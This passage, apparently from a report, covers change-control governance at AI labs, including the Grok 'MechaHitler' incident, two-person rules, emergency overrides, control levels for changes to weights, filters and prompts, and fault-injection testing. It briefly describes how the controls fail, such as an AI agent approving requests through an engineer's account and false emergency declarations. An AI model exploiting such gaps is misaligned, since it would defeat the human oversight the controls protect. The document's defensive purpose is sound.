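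Grok's failure in July had a different cause. At about 11 pm on July 7, xAI updated code that supplied Grok's instructions. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update unexpectedly brought back obsolete instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the old code and reorganized the system.

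Nobody had to evade a review this time, so a second approver might well have agreed to the update. An automated comparison of Grok's complete instructions before and after the change would have been a better control. It would have shown the obsolete lines as an unexplained addition, without requiring anyone to predict how the model would behave. A staged rollout would also have limited the number of people affected.

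Diagnosis may have been harder because xAI was also changing the system prompt. On July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that new instructions had told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased. The monitoring team that xAI had promised in May should have shortened the incident. Either it didn't recognize the problem quickly or it couldn't act on it. A monitoring team needs the authority to pause a chatbot or restore its previous version without waiting for a senior manager.

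### How two-person rules fail

Approval software distinguishes accounts rather than people, so one person can both make and approve a request if two engineers share a password or one of them stays signed in on a shared computer. Physical keys make this harder, but only if each person keeps their own. Similarly, an AI agent that works through an engineer's account may be able to approve requests in that engineer's name. A lab should give agents their own accounts and exclude them from approving sensitive actions.

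Emergency overrides are harder to deal with because labs need them to end outages quickly. Google lets engineers bypass its deployment check in an emergency if they give a reason. The system keeps a copy of the code and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the service, so there is still a record of what was deployed.

This works only if overrides are rare. Suppose a company makes 30,000 changes a day. If one in 1,000 uses the override, security staff have 30 cases a day to check, which is manageable. If the share rose to 20%, about the share of changes that some firms in the FCA review classed as emergencies, they would have 6,000 to check, and a malicious change would be easy to miss. Anthropic evidently sees exceptions as a problem too, since its 2025 plans included reducing the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them.

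It makes sense to allow an override for restoring a service but not for copying weights, because a company can undo a bad deployment after an alert but can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. For its highest security level, RAND would go further and forbid breaking security rules even when the whole system is down, though few companies would accept this for an ordinary chatbot.

The most common failure is probably people approving requests out of habit. Companies already rubber-stamp many ordinary changes, and someone who has approved 5,000 legitimate requests has little reason to expect that the next one is an attack. It helps to reduce the number of requests, for example by giving researchers tools that do routine work without exposing the weights, and to choose approvers who know the project well enough to find a false reason suspicious.

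How often approvers accept malicious requests is easy to measure, unlike the rate of real thefts. RAND recommends hiring outside experts to attack a lab's systems with employee credentials, and such a team could send fake requests to approvers. If the approvers accept 20 out of 50, the rule stops only 60% of attempts that use one compromised account. An attacker who could try three times would have a 78% chance of success, so a refused request should alert the security team immediately.

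## Sorting changes into levels of control

A lab that reviews every change lightly will sooner or later let someone copy model weights on a thin excuse. A lab that reviews every change heavily will tire out its reviewers on trivia. DORA lists treating all changes equally among the common mistakes in change approval, because people then can't concentrate on the few changes that need it. A lab therefore needs a quick way to sort changes, and five questions cover most of what matters:

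- Can the lab undo the change, and how quickly?
- How soon would a fault show?
- How far could a fault spread before someone stopped it?
- Could someone gain by abusing the change?
- Can the lab try it safely first?

The answers about undoing, noticing and spreading give a rough estimate of what a fault would cost:

L = r × s × (hours to notice + hours to undo) + K

Here r is the hourly loss if the fault reaches the whole system, s is the share of the system it actually reaches, and K is irreversible damage. Suppose r is $100,000, K is zero and a rollback takes ten minutes. A fault on a 1% canary that engineers notice after an hour costs about $1,200. The same fault on every machine costs $117,000, or $12 million if nobody notices it for five days.

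If 1.6% of changes are faulty and a reviewer catches a tenth of the faults, a review is worth about $2, $190 and $19,000 respectively under the break-even rule. Slow detection can therefore justify far more review than system size alone. For stolen weights, K is nearly the whole loss, so detecting the theft quickly barely reduces the loss.

### Four levels

| Level | Which changes belong here | Controls |
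|---|---|---|
| Routine | Easy to undo, with faults that show quickly and do little harm | Automated checks, an AI or human reviewer, a log entry |
| Staged | Could do serious harm, but a trial would probably reveal the fault | Approval by a colleague who knows the system, enforced by software; tests, a canary and automatic rollback |
| Owner-approved | Expensive to undo or slow to show a fault, with no adequate trial | The staged controls that apply, an expert's check of the technical basis, a saved copy to return to, and a named owner's consent |
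| Restricted | Someone could gain a great deal by abusing it | Two people from a short list, a stated reason, an expiry date and a log that staff can't edit |

The restricted level guards against bad intentions and the other three against accidents, so a change can be both restricted and staged. A request to read the weights needs two people but no week-long trial. A new mix of training data needs a lot of thought, but probably not an expiry date.

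None of the levels sends individual changes to a board, although a board can decide where the boundaries lie.

### Eight changes at a frontier lab

An inference kernel, one of the changes in the table, is a small program that performs one of the model's calculations on a chip.

| Change | Can the lab undo it? | When would a fault show? | How far could it spread? | Gain from abuse | Safe trial? | Level |
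|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard edit | In minutes | When someone looks | The dashboard's readers | Little | Yes | Routine |
| GPU driver | Yes, except lost work | Minutes to weeks | A cluster | Some | Yes, on spare machines | Staged; owner-approved if a replay gives different results |
| Training code during a run | Only by returning to a good checkpoint | Minutes to weeks | The whole run | Some | Partly, by replay | Owner-approved; staged if a replay gives identical results |
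| Inference kernel | In minutes | Days to weeks | Every user | Some | Yes, by comparing output probabilities | Staged, with a long soak |
| System prompt | In minutes | Hours to weeks | Every user | Some | Partly | Staged, with broad evaluations |
| Safety filter | Yes, but not the harm done meanwhile | Perhaps never | Every user | High | Yes, with test requests | Staged; also restricted if it could weaken protection |
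| Permission on model weights | Yes, but not a copy already made | Perhaps never | One copy is enough | Very high | No | Restricted |
| New model release | Yes, unless the lab publishes the weights | Hours to months | Every user | Some | Partly | Owner-approved, after safety evaluations |

All eight levels are judgements, and some have better evidence than others. Rolling out a driver in stages has the best support, because Microsoft's Gandalf missed very few of the known faults in Azure's staged rollouts. For training code, ByteDance's quick rollbacks and Hugging Face's restarted run show why the level should depend on the result of a replay.

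The entries for kernels, prompts and releases rely on a few published failures at Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, which show how such changes can go wrong but not how often they do. The case for restricting access to weights relies on RAND's experts and on reasoning about attackers, because nobody has counted how many thefts such restrictions prevent.

The dashboard entry is based only on judgement. As an exception, edits to dashboards that on-call staff depend on should be staged, because an edit that hides a rising error rate could delay the response to an outage.

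FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, also sorts changes by asking questions in a fixed order. Under its *Significant Change Notification* (2026), routine patches need no notice. A company must give notice of "adaptive" changes, such as an operating system update with known complications, within ten business days after finishing them. For "transformative" changes, such as moving to a different underlying cloud provider, it must announce its first plans at least 30 business days ahead.

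FedRAMP counts adding a model to an approved AI service as an adaptive change if no government data goes to a new service. The table puts new models under much stricter control. The difference makes sense because FedRAMP is mainly concerned with the security of government data, while a lab also has to worry about what the model does.

### Permission in advance

An approver can avoid delaying each change by approving a whole class of changes in advance. ITIL's standard changes work this way for routine jobs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the same for a harder case, AI medical devices whose makers want to keep improving them. A maker normally needs new permission for each significant change. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without asking again.

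FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change in specific terms, including how often updates will come and whether software will install them automatically.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance.
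- The impact assessment covers the risks and benefits of each change, the way the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and still recommends these three parts.

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the new version passes, the maker updates the labelling, tells users, records the change and releases the new version.

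If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to claim this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A maker of skin-lesion software could add smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but it would have to go back to FDA to add a thermal camera or offer a version to patients instead of doctors.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the maker doesn't follow the protocol. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, stresses that companies must implement the changes exactly as planned. If a new version fails its test because of the planned change, the maker should record the failure and not release that version. Rewriting the plan generally requires a new submission, so a maker can't lower the pass mark after seeing the result. A nuclear operator using 10 CFR 50.59, by contrast, analyses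 each change when it comes up and has more room to argue for the answer it wants.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original, and its developers did not use any patient's data for both training and testing.

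Few companies have followed this route. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. The researchers called this a missed opportunity but couldn't identify the barriers. The count doesn't show whether devices with plans are safer or improve faster. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a company defines in its first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how much detail the company must give.

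A lab could write a plan like this for its GPU drivers. The owner of a training run might agree in advance to any minor update that carries the supplier's signature, gives identical results in a replay, and runs for a day on 64 GPUs without slowing them by more than 1%. Engineers could then install these updates on spare machines without asking. The plan would not cover new major versions or updates that need a different CUDA library.

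Plans will be harder to write for prompts and filters, because the lab must specify good behaviour in advance. FDA faces the same problem with generative AI. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper, not guidance, asked for comments by October 19, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for controlling changes range from a note in the company's own records to prior FDA permission. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That exchange is reasonable for faults that monitoring would reveal in time to prevent serious harm, but not for faults that do irreversible damage first.

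### Emergency changes

A change is an emergency if waiting for the normal controls would probably do more harm than skipping them. Restarting a stalled frontier run qualifies, but releasing a feature that a customer wants by Friday doesn't. One workable procedure is:

1. The on-call engineer declares an emergency, writes the reason in the log and calls a second on-call person.
2. They look first for an action the lab has already tested, such as pausing a rollout or restoring the previous version.
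3. They may skip the owner's approval, the soak period and slow tests. They still run the quick automated checks and, if they can spare five minutes, try the change on a small share of machines.
4. The system alerts the owner and gives the change an expiry date.
5. Within one working day, someone who didn't make the change reviews it and runs the skipped tests. The owner then decides whether to keep it.

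In an emergency, the engineer may continue alone if the second person doesn't answer within five minutes, unless the change is restricted. One person should still be able to make restricted changes that make the system safer, such as revoking a permission or shutting down a service. Granting access to weights or turning off a filter should always take two people, since an attacker could falsely declare an emergency.

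FedRAMP similarly lets a company make even a transformative change without advance notice in an emergency, but the company must afterward notify everyone concerned, supply the missing documents and complete the assessment.

DORA suggests making the normal process fast enough to handle emergencies too. If a staged change takes 20 minutes from approval to full release, engineers have little reason to bypass the controls, and they already know the procedure when something breaks. A lab should also track the share of changes declared emergencies, because a high share, like those at some firms in the FCA review, suggests that the normal process is too slow or the definition of an emergency is too loose.

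### How sorting goes wrong

Engineers have a reason to call a change routine, because routine changes go out sooner. They may also split a large change into pieces that each look harmless. A lab can reduce mislabelling by having software set the level of control based on the files, machines and permissions a change touches. Any engineer could raise the level, but lowering it would require the agreement of someone outside the project.

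The lab can then check a random sample of routine changes for wrong labels. If 2% are mislabeled, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. FedRAMP makes this kind of audit possible by requiring companies to keep records of how they classified each potentially significant change.

Some changes get no label because the lab doesn't know about them. Most firms in the FCA review didn't track their suppliers' changes, although changes caused 22% of the incidents at third parties. A lab that rents computers from a cloud company has the same problem, so it should run its production tests on a schedule as well as after its own changes.

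A level of control can also keep rising and never come down. A manager who adds an approval after an outage looks responsible, while one who removes an approval will get the blame for the next outage. If a control added after an incident expires after 90 days, someone has to make the case for renewing it. The absence of disasters since the incident is a poor argument for either keeping or dropping the control. The lab should ask whether the control would have stopped the original incident and whether it catches similar faults in a test.

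Regulators can also reduce the level of control. FedRAMP has moved from requiring companies to request permission for significant changes to requiring them to give notice. It can still make a particular company get advance approval as part of a corrective action plan, so the stricter rule applies only to companies with problems to correct.

Sorting changes one at a time also misses how they interact. Anthropic's load-balancing change in August 2025 would have been harmless without an older routing bug. Firms told the FCA that the most consistent risk factor in a project was its dependence on other projects. FDA asks for an assessment of cumulative effects, but nobody can test every combination of changes in a long list. Ten changes can combine in 1,023 ways. This is a good reason to follow FDA's advice and limit the number of changes in a plan.

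Gradual decline is easier to prevent because a lab can compare each update with the last version it fully evaluated. The FDA recommends testing a new version of a medical device against both the original and the previous version. Comparing it with the previous version also reveals a sudden drop in performance that still leaves the device within its set margin of the original.

### Testing the scheme

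A lab can test its controls by planting faults in proposed changes and recording which steps catch them. It should run every step on every planted fault, including those that an earlier step has caught, because otherwise it can't tell what each step adds. The results for 200 faults might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Step | Faults caught | Faults that only this step caught | Typical wait |
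|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 110 | 40 | 10 minutes |
| Colleague's review | 70 | 15 | 3 hours |
| Canary | 90 | 35 | 1 hour |
| Owner's approval | 30 | 1 | 1 day |

The owner in this example catches 15% of the faults, but another step would have caught all but one of those. Unless that one fault was very damaging, the lab could drop the owner's approval for this kind of change and save a day. With 200 faults, the catch rate for automated tests is accurate to within about seven percentage points.

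Reviewers should know that the lab plants faults, but not where it plants them. The canary has to run on copied traffic, and a final automatic block must keep the planted faults away from real users and training runs. The method's main weakness is that people can plant only the faults they can imagine. Recreating the lab's own past incidents helps, though the next serious fault may resemble none of them.

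Waiting time is easier to measure. DORA recommends tracking how long changes wait for approval and what share of low-, medium- and high-risk changes need a person's approval. An average can hide the worst delays, so a lab should also report the wait for the slowest tenth of changes. The lab shouldn't set a target of zero failed changes, which Forrester warns can be destructive. People could meet such a target by releasing less or by not recording failures.

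A lab can run an experiment on low-risk changes. After an engineer submits a change, software randomly assigns it to human review or to automated checks alone. Because the assignment comes after submission, it can't affect how carefully the engineer prepares the change. Randomization also avoids the selection problem in Meta's results on automated review.

Suppose 0.5% of low-risk changes fail with human review, and the lab wants to know whether the rate would rise to 0.7% without it. The usual formula, with 5% significance and 80% power, gives about 23,400 changes in each group. A lab that makes 15,000 low-risk changes a day would have enough in just over three days, but would then have to wait for faults to appear. The average firm in the FCA review, with 35,000 changes of all kinds a year, would need more than a year.

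Even a very large lab should not use this method to study serious failures, because too many would occur during the experiment. If one in 100,000 unreviewed changes causes a disaster and review would prevent half of these disasters, the same formula requires 4.7 million changes in each group. At 30,000 changes a day, the lab could finish in under a year, but by then it would have had about 70 disasters.

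A record without serious failures isn't informative on its own. If a lab makes 1,000 owner-approved changes without one, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 330, at 95% confidence.

A lab can learn more from its small failures by recording how long each fault went unnoticed, what share of the system it reached and how long the repair took. These are the quantities in the cost formula, and they can reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster. If minor faults in the inference service regularly go unnoticed for a week, a major silent fault could too, and the lab should improve its monitoring even if its change failure rate is low.
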